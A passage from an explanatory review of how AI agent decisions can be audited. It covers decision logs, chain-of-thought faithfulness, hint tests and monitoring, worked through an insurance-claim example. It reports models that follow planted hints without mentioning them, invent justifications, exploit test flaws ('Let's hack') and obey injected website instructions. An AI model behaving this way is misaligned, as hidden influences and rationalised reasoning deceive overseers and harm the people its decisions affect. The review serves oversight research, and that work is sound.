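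Reconstructability is also easy to inflate. On a strict reading, the refusal scores 0 because the agent never discusses paying. Adding the sentence "I considered paying the claim" could raise the score to 1, whether or not the agent had weighed that option.

### Where the chain breaks

Suppose the insurer divides the work between three agents. A coordinator reads the claim file and asks one agent to check the documents and another to check the claims history. Its request to the document agent includes the words "probable fraud, look for problems". The document agent replies that the certificate is late, and the coordinator refuses the claim. The coordinator cites the reply and the document agent cites the certificate, so each agent's reasoning looks complete. But the note affected the decision through the coordinator's request, which neither agent cites.

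*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes such a decision as a graph of delegated sub-decisions. Each agent would have to log the task it received, a structured reason for its choices, the tasks it passed on and its output, and shared identifiers would connect the records. Raza and colleagues similarly suggest linking the packets from individual agents. If the document agent runs on another company's closed model, the insurer can log the request and the reply but not the reasoning between them.

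Synthetic tests in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) give a rough idea of how difficult it is to trace a decision. A program tried to recover seven properties of each decision, such as its inputs and the policy behind it. Average completeness was 85.0% for a single agent within one system and 53.6% for several agents working across systems. These averages count the model's reasoning as fully recovered, although the program had no access to it. Without that credit, which is one seventh of the score, the averages fall to 70.7% and 39.3%.

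The program also had to find where one decision ended and the next began. Its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection and falls with missed or false boundaries, was 0.84 for single-agent systems but 0.13 for multi-agent systems, where it treated almost every tool call as a boundary. Solozobov acknowledges that the synthetic cases had the expected problems built in, so the results show how the method behaves and not how often real records fail.

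A summary of the reasoning breaks the chain lower down. With a hosted model, the insurer's record of the reasoning might be only the sentence "The agent compared the certificate with the policy and found it late." A reader could link this sentence to both documents but could not tell what the summariser had left out. Replaying the run would not settle this, because a different summary could come from a change in either the reasoning or the summarising. The tool calls and their results would still be traceable.

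Because the model's output is partly random, the insurer can either try to reproduce the original run or test how often the outcome changes. Reproducing the run requires the same software, hardware and random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. Even then, a small numerical difference can change one token and everything after it. To test how often the outcome changes, the insurer can run the model again with new seeds, perhaps 20 times. If 14 runs end in refusal and 6 in payment, the four steps cannot explain why this customer was refused rather than paid. In both cases, the insurer should reuse the stored tool results, because a new search of the claims history might now return the refused claim as well.

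If a vendor withdraws a model version, its customers can no longer replay the decisions that version made. Running the successor tests a different model, even if the record gives the correct version number. A hash doesn't solve this, because it can only confirm that a saved copy is genuine. The decision then drops to the fourth rung at best, where an outsider can still reconstruct it from the record. The insurer can avoid this by keeping a copy of its open-weight model.

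### Can an agent's record ever be complete?

In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov argues that agents cannot fully fill any of the schema's six properties. Rule-based systems fill five, systems that combine rules and trained models fill three, and trained models with human review fill one. The argument covers systems in which several agents delegate work and choose their words partly at random. It excludes simpler single agents like the insurer's, so the insurer's agent is a useful comparison.

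| Property | Rating for multi-agent systems | Solozobov's reason | The insurer's single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision context | Partial | Each agent has its own piece of the context | One log can store all the inputs |
| Decision logic | Opaque | The model's reasoning is random and inaccessible | The insurer can store and rerun the model |
| Decision boundary | Unfillable | No record shows where one outcome gives way to another | The agent has no fixed threshold for "promptly" |
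| Quality indicators | Opaque | Signals are internal, with no defined way to combine them | Confidence needs separate measurement |
| Human override | Unfillable | Limits of authority are unclear along the chain | A handler can reverse the refusal and log the change |
| Temporal metadata | Partial | The agents' logs have no common order | One ordered log, with a hash chain added |

The score of zero depends heavily on the definition of "fillable". A property counts only if the system produces the evidence by design, with no added logging. Even rule-based systems miss one property, because a hash chain needs extra software. An insurer that installs such software can do better than its agent's default score. For multi-agent systems, Solozobov expects better logging to raise each of four properties to "partial", or strengthen it if it is already there, provided every agent cooperates. Logic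 and boundary would remain unattainable.

The ratings for decision logic apply different standards to conventional trained models and language models. A conventional model counts as fillable because its owner can store the weights and get the same output from the same input, even though nobody can read its reasoning in those weights. The insurer can also store its language model's weights and fix the random seed. If exact repetition is enough, the language model should also count as fillable wherever the insurer can achieve it. If the logic also has to be understandable, the conventional model should not count as fillable.

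The term "decision boundary" has different meanings in the two papers. In the original schema, it records which other systems contributed to a decision, and Solozobov rates it as fully recordable for trained models. In the later paper, it means the dividing line between possible outcomes, such as the number of days after which a certificate is late. An agent may have no such line, but it can still log which systems and people supplied its inputs.

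*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) uses a program to check six trace formats, including those of Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, against a related list of seven properties. The program recovered the agent's action from all six formats, the full inputs from five, the policy behind the action from three and the reasoning from none. The evidence is limited because each format was tested on only one handmade example. The result for reasoning also partly reflects the program's rule of labeling model reasoning as opaque. The insurer's raw log would include reasoning text, but it would not prove that the text is faithful.

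The remaining objection is that an agent's stated reasons may cite rules that had no effect on its output. Solozobov therefore wants such reasons backed by checks run by ordinary software. The insurer could define "promptly" as within two days and block any refusal for lateness unless the certificate came after that. Such a refusal would then require a late certificate. But if the agent could still choose to pay despite a late certificate, the check would not show whether it refused this claim because of the fraud note.

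## What it means for stated reasoning to be faithful

Much of the later work takes its definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which defines a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Jacovi and Goldberg also pointed out that nobody had settled what a model's reasoning process is, or how to compare two such processes. Many disagreements about faithfulness stem from these unsettled questions.

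### Properties that look like faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons that played no part in the prediction. People's ratings cannot reveal that an explanation is unfaithful, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model. Even a useful explanation can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system works.

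Stated reasoning can be faithful without being correct. If the insurance agent miscounts three days as five, refuses the claim because of that count, and gives the count as its reason, its account is wrong but faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists four criteria for a faithful chain of thought: its steps are relevant to the answer, the answer depends on them, they include every critical cause, and the logic is sound. The paper calls the four jointly necessary, but also says that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly. It is better not to require soundness, since auditors need faithful accounts of bad decisions most of all.

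Self-consistency is agreement among a model's own outputs. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model's stated reasoning compared hemispheres, and it answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no, contradicting its first answer, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little between continents. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the reversed one.

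In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that existing faithfulness tests measure self-consistency instead. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and explanations through separate internal processes that happen to agree. Self-consistency across separate runs may not even be necessary. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a reworded question might lead a model to recall different facts, in which case each account could be faithful to its own run. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they found traces of the bias in the model's internal values before the reasoning began.

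An account is complete if it includes everything that mattered to the decision. If the late certificate and the fraud note both contributed to the refusal, the agent's four steps are accurate but incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers often mistake such gaps for unfaithfulness. Their faithful@k study, in which a model gets several attempts to mention a hint, supports this for some hints but not others.

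Monitorability is whether a particular reader, human or software, can detect or predict a particular property of the model's behaviour from the text. If the agent had written "this customer seems dishonest, look for grounds to refuse", a reviewer checking for prejudice would flag that sentence even though it doesn't mention the note.

### The argument behind most tests

Nobody can yet compare a chain of thought with a full account of the computation behind it, so many tests look for signs that the text had an effect. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the model still gave the same answer. The reasoning behind such tests can be set out in four lines:

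1. If the stated reasoning produced the answer, the answer depends on it.
2. If the answer depends on the stated reasoning, changing the reasoning changes the answer.
3. The reasoning changed, but the answer did not.
4. So the stated reasoning did not produce the answer.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true, but each of them can be false.

#### Answers with two adequate causes

Reasoning can produce an answer even if something else would have produced the same answer without it. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. The table shows three invented versions of the insurance case, which differ in what causes the agent to refuse.

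| Claim file | Only the note counts | Either one is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late certificate, note | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Late certificate, no note | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
| Certificate on time, note | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Certificate on time, no note | Pay | Pay | Pay |

If either the lateness or the note is enough for a refusal, an insurer that changes one at a time gets a refusal every time and may conclude that neither mattered. It has to change both to see their effect. The same can happen when the insurer edits the written steps. The argument about lateness may have led to the refusal, but if the insurer removes it, the note can lead to a refusal instead.

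Language models may often have several routes to the same answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model asked for the square root of 144 might remember that 12 × 12 is 144, calculate the root and match the question to similar ones, all at once. Sometimes another route takes over only when the usual one is blocked, which researchers call the Hydra effect. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) puts a limit on what removing a single step can reveal. If a model has k independent routes and each is sufficient to reach the answer, the removal disrupts at most 1/k of them. With four routes, at least three remain, and the answer stays the same. Even if the model used the step, the step then looks decorative, meaning that it reads as reasoning but has almost no effect on the answer.

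#### Steps that check an answer

An answer can also depend on a step even when deleting that step doesn't change the answer. In Raschka's toy problem, the model tries 3 and 7, then checks that their sum is 10 and their product 21. Deleting the check doesn't change the answer, but if the check had failed, the model would probably have kept looking, as it did after trying 5 and 5. A researcher would have to make the check fail to find out whether it mattered.

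Inserting a false result into a model's reasoning causes a different problem, because the model may be able to detect the error, and some models openly correct it. The blogger nostalgebraist illustrates this with a thought experiment in a 2024 forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. A machine takes control of your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. It then lets you choose the last word of the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is". If you say "French", the experimenter marks you as unfaithful because your answer did not follow from the reasoning you were made to say. The test shows that you prefer a true answer to a consistent one, but not how you reason without interference.

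The change also has to be relevant. If the insurer edits step 2 from three days late to five days late, the certificate is still late, so the agent has no reason to decide differently.

#### Changes that a single rerun misses

An edit can also affect the agent's decision without changing the answer in a particular rerun. The agent can only pay or refuse, so its answer is a coarse measure. If an edit lowers the chance of refusal from 95% to 60%, the effect is large, but a single rerun will probably still end in refusal.

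#### Accurate reports of a choice already made

Stated reasoning may be faithful even if it did not produce the answer. The agent might decide to refuse as soon as it reads that the certificate is late, and then write four steps that correctly give this as the reason. Editing the steps would not change the refusal, because both come from the same earlier computation. nostalgebraist expects this pattern on easy questions, where the model does not need to write anything down. Lanham and colleagues accept that whether reasoning comes before or after the decision does not determine whether it is faithful.

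There is some evidence that after-the-fact reasoning and unfaithful reasoning tend to occur on different questions. Researchers commonly treat reasoning as after the fact if the model gives the same answer with and without it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that such agreement was most common when the model already leaned strongly towards an answer, while unfaithfulness was more likely when it leaned only weakly.

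An answer that changes along with the reasoning does not prove faithfulness either. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the written text rather than through a shortcut that bypasses it. But part of the prompt can influence the answer through the text without being mentioned there. The fraud note might lead the agent to read "promptly" strictly in step 4, which might then lead to the refusal. Changing step 4 would reverse the decision, yet the steps would still not mention the note's role. Zaman and Srivastava found effects of this kind in three small models. They took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint it did not mention, and paired this reasoning with the original question, without the hint. The hinted answer still became more probable.

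So an unchanged answer is only a reason to investigate further. Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure.

### Omissions and misstatements

A faulty account can omit something that influenced the decision or cite something that did not. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish reasoning that only loses information from reasoning that actively misleads.

It is often hard to tell whether stated reasoning is misleading or only incomplete. When a model follows a hint and gives other reasons for its answer, Barez and colleagues call the reasoning misleading, while Zaman and Srivastava think it may only be incomplete. The three versions of the insurance case suggest a way to decide. If the note and the late certificate were each enough on their own, the four steps give one adequate reason and omit the other. If only the note counted, step 4 is wrong to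 give lateness as the cause. If both were needed, lateness was a real reason, but the steps wrongly present it as enough on its own.

Barez and colleagues don't always apply their own distinction convincingly. In one study they describe, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with shortcuts that resemble a lookup table, but its stated explanation was that it added digit by digit and carried the one. They classify this explanation as lossy rather than false, but it was false if the model did no carrying.

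How much each failure matters depends on the reader. An omission is probably worse for the traveller, who can check and dispute the stated reason but cannot tell from the refusal that there was also a note to dispute.

For someone debugging a system, a false account of its reasoning can be worse than an incomplete one. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, while its stated reasoning reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers would look for a fault in detection, when it lies in classification. An incomplete account would give them fewer clues but wouldn't direct them to the wrong part of the system.

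A safety monitor (a person or program that watches for dangerous behaviour) can tolerate both failures as long as the text still reveals the behaviour. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an example. A model receives a maths problem that it cannot solve, along with a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. It writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The dream is invented, so the reasoning fails what METR calls strict faithfulness. It passes a relaxed version, which requires the text either to show every major step or to acknowledge the clue. A monitor could easily see that the model had not solved the problem.

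### Can a few sentences represent billions of parameters?

The insurance agent's four steps are a few dozen words long, while the model that produced them may have billions of weights. Barez and colleagues doubt that such a text can usually be faithful. They argue that a language model does many things in parallel, so a single line of argument can capture at most one of its routes to an answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so for some inputs it will differ from the real process. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find.

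An explanation can omit nearly everything and still be right about the causes. "She missed her flight because the taxi was late" can be faithful without describing how the engine works. The technical version of this idea is causal abstraction. A simple model correctly abstracts a complicated one if changing its parts has the same results as making the corresponding changes in the complicated one. For the refusal, the simple model might be "late certificate, so refuse". It would be correct if altering the agent's internal values so that it treats the certificate as on time made the agent pay.

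Barez and colleagues use causal abstraction in their own definition of faithfulness, and they accept that a chain of thought need not mention every internal computation. They therefore disagree with the defenders of chain of thought mostly about how often real chains of thought meet the standard. Hard tasks give more reason for optimism, because the model uses the text as working memory and a reader sees some of what the model worked with.

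A particular decision may not have an explanation that is both simple and correct. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied a model that often switched to a wrong answer when the prompt claimed that an expert endorsed it. In seven tests, they copied internal values from runs without the claim into runs with it, but could not isolate a compact mechanism behind the switch. They caution that one may still exist.

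Human explanations are incomplete too, and nostalgebraist asks why anyone should expect more from a language model. Barez and colleagues reply that people in critical jobs can be cross-examined against documents, and that training can teach a model to separate its reasoning from its words, which people do not normally learn to do. They add that researchers may inspect a model's internals but not a person's mind. The argument about training is the weakest, since officials also learn to write reasons that will survive an appeal. The possibility of inspection is a better argument for holding models to a higher standard, at least where the inspection methods work.

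Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation method might be faithful enough for one model or task but not another, or only for some inputs, or even a single input. One way to measure the degree is to test whether the reasoning helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) does this with an observer that predicts a model's answer to an altered question, first without the model's original reasoning and then with it. Suppose the insurer prepares 20 altered claims, and a reader predicts 11 of the agent's decisions correctly without the four steps and 17 with them. The steps are then informative about how the agent decides. But the test measures faithfulness only for the factors that the insurer varied, so if all 20 files contain the fraud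 note, the result doesn't show whether the note mattered.

### Reasoning that is useful without being fully faithful

Korbak and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can be worth monitoring even if it does not represent the model's whole reasoning process. They say it may reveal misbehaviour because models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks and often do so on easier ones. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" after reading planted instructions. A monitor can act on such sentences without knowing what else influenced the model.

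A chain of thought that looks innocent is much weaker evidence. Korbak and colleagues warn that harmful reasoning may stay inside the model when the task doesn't require written reasoning, and that even on hard tasks the model may write out only the harmless part. The insurance claim doesn't require written reasoning, so we can infer very little from the agent's silence about the note.

METR's results support the case for monitoring. METR gave models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Another model, o3, then read the reasoning without seeing the clues and judged whether the solver had used one. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that did not. It still detected about 99% when the clue was simple enough for the solver to understand without written reasoning.

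These rates may not hold for other tasks. When a model copies the answer to a hard problem, the steps that should lead to it are obviously missing, but a prejudiced refusal can look much like a fair one. False alarms can also outnumber correct detections when the behaviour is rare. If 100 of the insurer's 10,000 monthly refusals depended on a fraud note, a detector as accurate as METR's would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 376 of the others. The rates also come from tests of 2025 models. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that newer models are increasingly able to work without written reasoning, which casts doubt on the future of monitoring, although its experiments suggest that training can improve monitorability.

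According to the same paper, monitoring can fail because the text lacks the relevant information, because the information is there but hard to understand, or because the monitor misjudges a clear text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility and coverage, which correspond roughly to the first two problems. Only a test with an actual monitor can reveal the third. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes one such test, in which researchers change an agent's input, see whether its behaviour changes, and check whether a monitor can infer the corresponding change in its reasoning. For the insurer, that would mean running cases with and without the fraud note and asking a reviewer to tell from the steps which runs the note had affected.

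More faithful reasoning does not guarantee better monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures even where the model demonstrably needed its written reasoning to reach the answer. Li and colleagues found a case where the problem lay with the monitor. Interventions inside a model that analyzed possible security flaws had given some evidence that its stated reasoning was connected to its verdicts. They asked a jury of three language models to assess these analyses, and gave the jury the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. The jury chose the right label for 42% of the analyses, while always choosing "correct" would have scored 53%.

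Monitoring can also succeed when nobody knows whether the reasoning is faithful. In Li and colleagues' experiment with expert endorsements, a monitor correctly identified whether the endorsement had changed the answer in all 22 test cases. A rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning was not needed. They apply this result to a university that wants to audit a tutoring assistant, and conclude that it could use the monitor to flag answers swayed by endorsements in similar cases, but should not present the reasoning to students as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

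## Testing whether the model mentions what influenced it

A hint test plants a cue in a model's input and checks whether a model influenced by the cue mentions it in its stated reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). They attributed an answer to an authority figure, or arranged the examples in a prompt so that the answers followed a positional pattern. These cues changed models' answers on hard reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations did not mention them. Because the researchers planted the cue themselves, they knew one thing that had influenced the answer.

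### From a planted note to a percentage

Suppose the insurer wants to know how often its agent mentions an employee's fraud note that changed the decision. With invented numbers, the test runs as follows:

1. The insurer runs 1,000 past claims without a note. The agent pays 600. Only these can show the note's effect, because the note points towards refusal.
2. It adds "probably fraud" to the 600 files and runs them again. The agent now refuses 150, and the insurer keeps these for the later steps.
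3. It runs the 600 once more without the note, to measure chance switching. The agent refuses 30, so the note probably accounts for about 120 of the 150 refusals.
4. A person or a judge model reads the stated reasoning in the 150 refusals. In 36 of them, it credits the note.
5. The acknowledgement rate is 36/150, or 24%, before the correction for chance and 36/120, or 30%, after it. The correction assumes that none of the chance refusals credit the note.

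Most published tests use multiple-choice questions, which make chance switching easier to estimate. With four options, two are neither the model's first answer nor the hinted one. If 20 of 100 answers move to those two, an even spread would put another 10 on the hinted option by chance. So if 40 answers move to the hinted option, about 30 of them count as swayed by the hint. The insurer can't make this estimate because its agent has no third option. *CRoS* (2026), a training study, avoids most of the problem of chance switching by using open-ended questions that the model first answered correctly, then hinting at a wrong answer that the model is unlikely to reach by guessing.

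The fourth step needs a rule for what counts as credit. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that repeated the test on newer models in 2026, required the reasoning both to mention the hint and to depend on it. Under this rule, "The file suggests fraud, so I read the deadline strictly" would count, but "The file mentions fraud, but I am judging only the documents" would not, even if the note had changed the decision. Judges apply such rules differently, and a companion study by Young (2026) shows that the choice of judge changes the measured rates.

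An acknowledgement rate describes the agent's habits, but an auditor can learn little from it about any one refusal. Suppose all 1,000 files contain the note and the agent also refuses the 400 claims that it refused before. It then refuses 550 claims, 120 of them (22%) because of the note. If an auditor picks a refusal that does not credit the note, the chance that the note decided it falls only to 84 in 514, or 16%.

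### The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1

The best-known hint test is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. There were six kinds of hint:

- a person's opinion, such as a Stanford professor's
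- an earlier answer attributed to the model
- a black square that marks the right option in the examples and the hinted option in the real question
- metadata that includes an answer
- grading code that accepts only the hinted option
- a message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer.

On average across hint types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the answers that the hint had influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. For the group of hints that includes the message about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint was substantially longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving the hints out to be brief.

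To test whether training would help, the researchers trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and programming problems. Their theory was that a model that relies more on its written reasoning will reveal more in it. The model acknowledged hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. In another experiment, they rewarded the model for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. It learned to do this on more than 99% of the prompts, but in most of the test environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and it often invented a justification for the wrong answer. This is stronger evidence than the averages, because random answer changes can hardly matter when a model nearly always follows the hint, though it comes from a model trained to exploit hints.

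The Anthropic researchers acknowledge that their questions were easy enough for the models to use the hints without written reasoning. METR tested harder hints, such as one that the model had to decipher through a calculation. In 21,272 runs with hints that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly hid both the hint and the steps for working it out. The 25% therefore applies to short hints that need no working out, as a two-word fraud note would be, and is not the share of all Claude's reasoning that is faithful.

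### Twelve open-weight models

In March 2026, Young published a larger test of 12 open-weight models from nine families. It used 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, and every hint pointed to a wrong option. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers it swayed, a figure not corrected for chance. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this range. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion weights, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

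The kind of hint also made a large difference.

| Hint | Swayed answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer attributed to the model | 650 | 35.5% |
| Expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata with the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Answer expected by the grading system | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Answer obtained through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Young suggests that safety training makes models more likely to discuss rule-breaking than deference to other people. That may be right, but in Anthropic's test R1 acknowledged the unauthorised-access hints less often than hints overall, so the order probably depends on the wording and the model. The employee's note most resembles the hint that gives an expert's opinion. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B had an acknowledgement rate of 24.2% for that hint and 96.4% for the grading hint. An insurer using this model would learn little about how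 often it acknowledges fraud notes from its overall rate of 68.3%, and would need to test the agent with notes like those its employees write.

Young measured an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's 39%. Young's explanations are that the hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. The hints do differ noticeably, as Anthropic's message about unauthorised access left the model to decide whether to use the answer, while Young's told the model to use it.

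Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to the hint. Such words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the difference as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the models had to select one option, and a short answer omits most of the reasoning. The keyword search also counts cases where a model mentions the hint only to reject it.

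Someone who sees only the final answer can miss an influence that is obvious in the reasoning. In one example from Redwood Research, R1 had to choose the next step for an 87-year-old patient who refused insulin. Leaked grading code pointed to the option of seeking a legal guardian. R1's reasoning mentioned the code several times but concluded that the patient's refusal should be respected. Its final answer was nevertheless to seek a guardian, and it gave a page of reasonable arguments without mentioning the code. A customer who receives only a refusal letter could also miss what influenced the decision.

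### Newer models, and right and wrong hints

Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, that such tests had become uninformative because newer models seldom followed the hints. Redwood Research checked this with ten Claude models, ten GPT models, four Gemini models and six open-weight models, and found that all thirty still followed hints. Newer Claude models followed wrong hints less often than older ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still followed the black square on 24% of the eligible questions when the square marked a wrong option. The GPT models got worse at acknowledging hints. GPT-5 mentioned them fairly often, but the GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned wrong hints, even though they followed them more than most other models did.

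All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from how the test selects questions. A right hint can only change an answer that was wrong at first, and a model sometimes gets such a question right on a second attempt without help. Sonnet 4.5 did so about 15% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. In the hinted run, these answers look as if the model followed the hint without mentioning it. The usual correction for chance misses many of them because it assumes that chance switches are spread evenly over the options, when here they are concentrated on the right one.

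Redwood therefore asked each of these questions five times without a hint and dropped every question that the model got right at least once, about 41% of them. The median gap fell to 19 points but remained for all thirty models. Models may also mention a right hint and then solve the problem properly, which makes it unclear whether they used the hint. In a separate check, counting every mention as an acknowledgement reduced the gap to about 21 points. Applying both corrections might reduce it further. The figures for right hints also rest on few questions, between 14 and 63 from MMLU for most models, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

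The remaining gap may arise because a correct hint is not needed to justify the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that sentences in a chain of thought generally serve a purpose, and that a model may leave out a hint because mentioning it brings no benefit. A model nudged towards the right option can often find a sound argument for it that does not rely on the hint. A wrong option has no sound argument for it, so the hint may be the best reason available. If this is correct, the insurance agent is least likely to mention the fraud note when the file also contains a respectable ground for refusal, such as a late certificate, which is also when a reviewer is least likely to question the refusal.

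Redwood could not reproduce Anthropic's results for DeepSeek-R1. The model followed wrong hints far less often than in the original test, and Redwood could not identify why. The model's reasoning also seemed far more faithful, perhaps partly because of the judge. An automated research system ran Redwood's experiments under human direction, and the researcher in charge was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

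### Silence as incompleteness

Zaman and Srivastava accept that models often don't mention hints, but they count many of these omissions as incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness. On this view, a hint test measures whether a model reports one known influence, which is useful but narrower than faithfulness.

In Zaman and Srivastava's own hint tests, three small models failed to mention the hint in roughly 80% or more of the swayed answers. A larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, did somewhat better on a set of school science questions. It failed to mention a professor's opinion in 55 of 84 swayed answers (65%) and metadata in 147 of 156 (94%). Zaman and Srivastava then applied other faithfulness tests to the answers that left out the hint. For some models, more than half passed, meaning that the answer depended on the written reasoning or on knowledge expressed in one of its steps. This is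 evidence that the text was not mere decoration, but it does not help a reader who needs to know about the hint.

#### How faithful@k works

If a model omits a hint only because each explanation is selective, another attempt might include it. Zaman and Srivastava measure this with faithful@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k swayed answers mentions the hint. They sample 128 answers to each question and keep the n answers that switched to the hinted option. If c of these mention the hint, then

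faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that all k chosen answers are silent. The final score is an average over the questions.

Suppose the insurer collects 20 responses in which the note caused the model to refuse the traveller's claim, and 3 of them mention the note. Then faithful@1 is 3/20, or 15%. For five attempts, the score is 1 − 6,188/15,504, or 60%, and for ten it is 89%.

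When the hint was a professor's opinion, the small model gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while the two other small models stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference to the small models when the hint was metadata or black squares. Qwen-3-32B improved with more attempts for all three kinds of hint, and most for the professor's opinion.

#### What the scores can support

Zaman and Srivastava take the steady rise as a sign that the models' explanations were incomplete, rather than occasionally faithful by luck. But the formula makes the score rise with k whenever at least one answer mentions the hint, whatever the reason for the mention. They also argue that luck would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, but growth would differ if the starting rates differed enough. A hint that a model mentions in 15% of independent attempts has a 93% chance of being mentioned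 at least once in 16 attempts, while one mentioned in 0.1% of attempts has less than a 2% chance.

Errors by the judge model add up in the same way. In 100 answers that people also checked, the judge found only 31% of the real acknowledgements, and only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real. It wrongly reported an acknowledgement in about 11% of the answers that had none. If such errors were independent, a hint that the model never acknowledged would get a faithful@16 of about 85%. The flat results for metadata and black squares suggest that the judge rarely made this mistake with those hints, but it could have inflated the results for the professor's opinion. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests, but not faithful@k, on answers with no hint words and found much the same pattern.

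They attribute much of the silence to tight limits on the length of the reasoning. The experiment doesn't show this, because it gives the model more attempts without raising the length limit for each one. Anthropic also found that reasoning that left out the influence was longer, which is evidence against this explanation.

### What remains of the original result

The central observation from 2025, that models follow simple hints without mentioning them, has held up well across many developers and several generations of models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR got the same result as Anthropic, within the margin of error. The exact rates are not reliable, since they change with the wording, the questions and the judge. The original rates for right hints also probably include some answers that the hint did not cause. The 39% for R1 is especially doubtful because two later tests produced much higher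 figures.

Given the objection about incompleteness, an explanation isn't necessarily false because it leaves out an influence, though Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful. But the traveller receives only one refusal, so it doesn't help them that the agent would have mentioned the note in one of 16 other runs.

Those other runs are more useful to an insurer when it suspects nothing in particular, because in one of them the model may mention an influence that nobody had thought to look for. If the insurer already suspects the note, deleting it and rerunning the claim is a more direct test.

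### Influences that nobody planted, and reasoning that nobody can read

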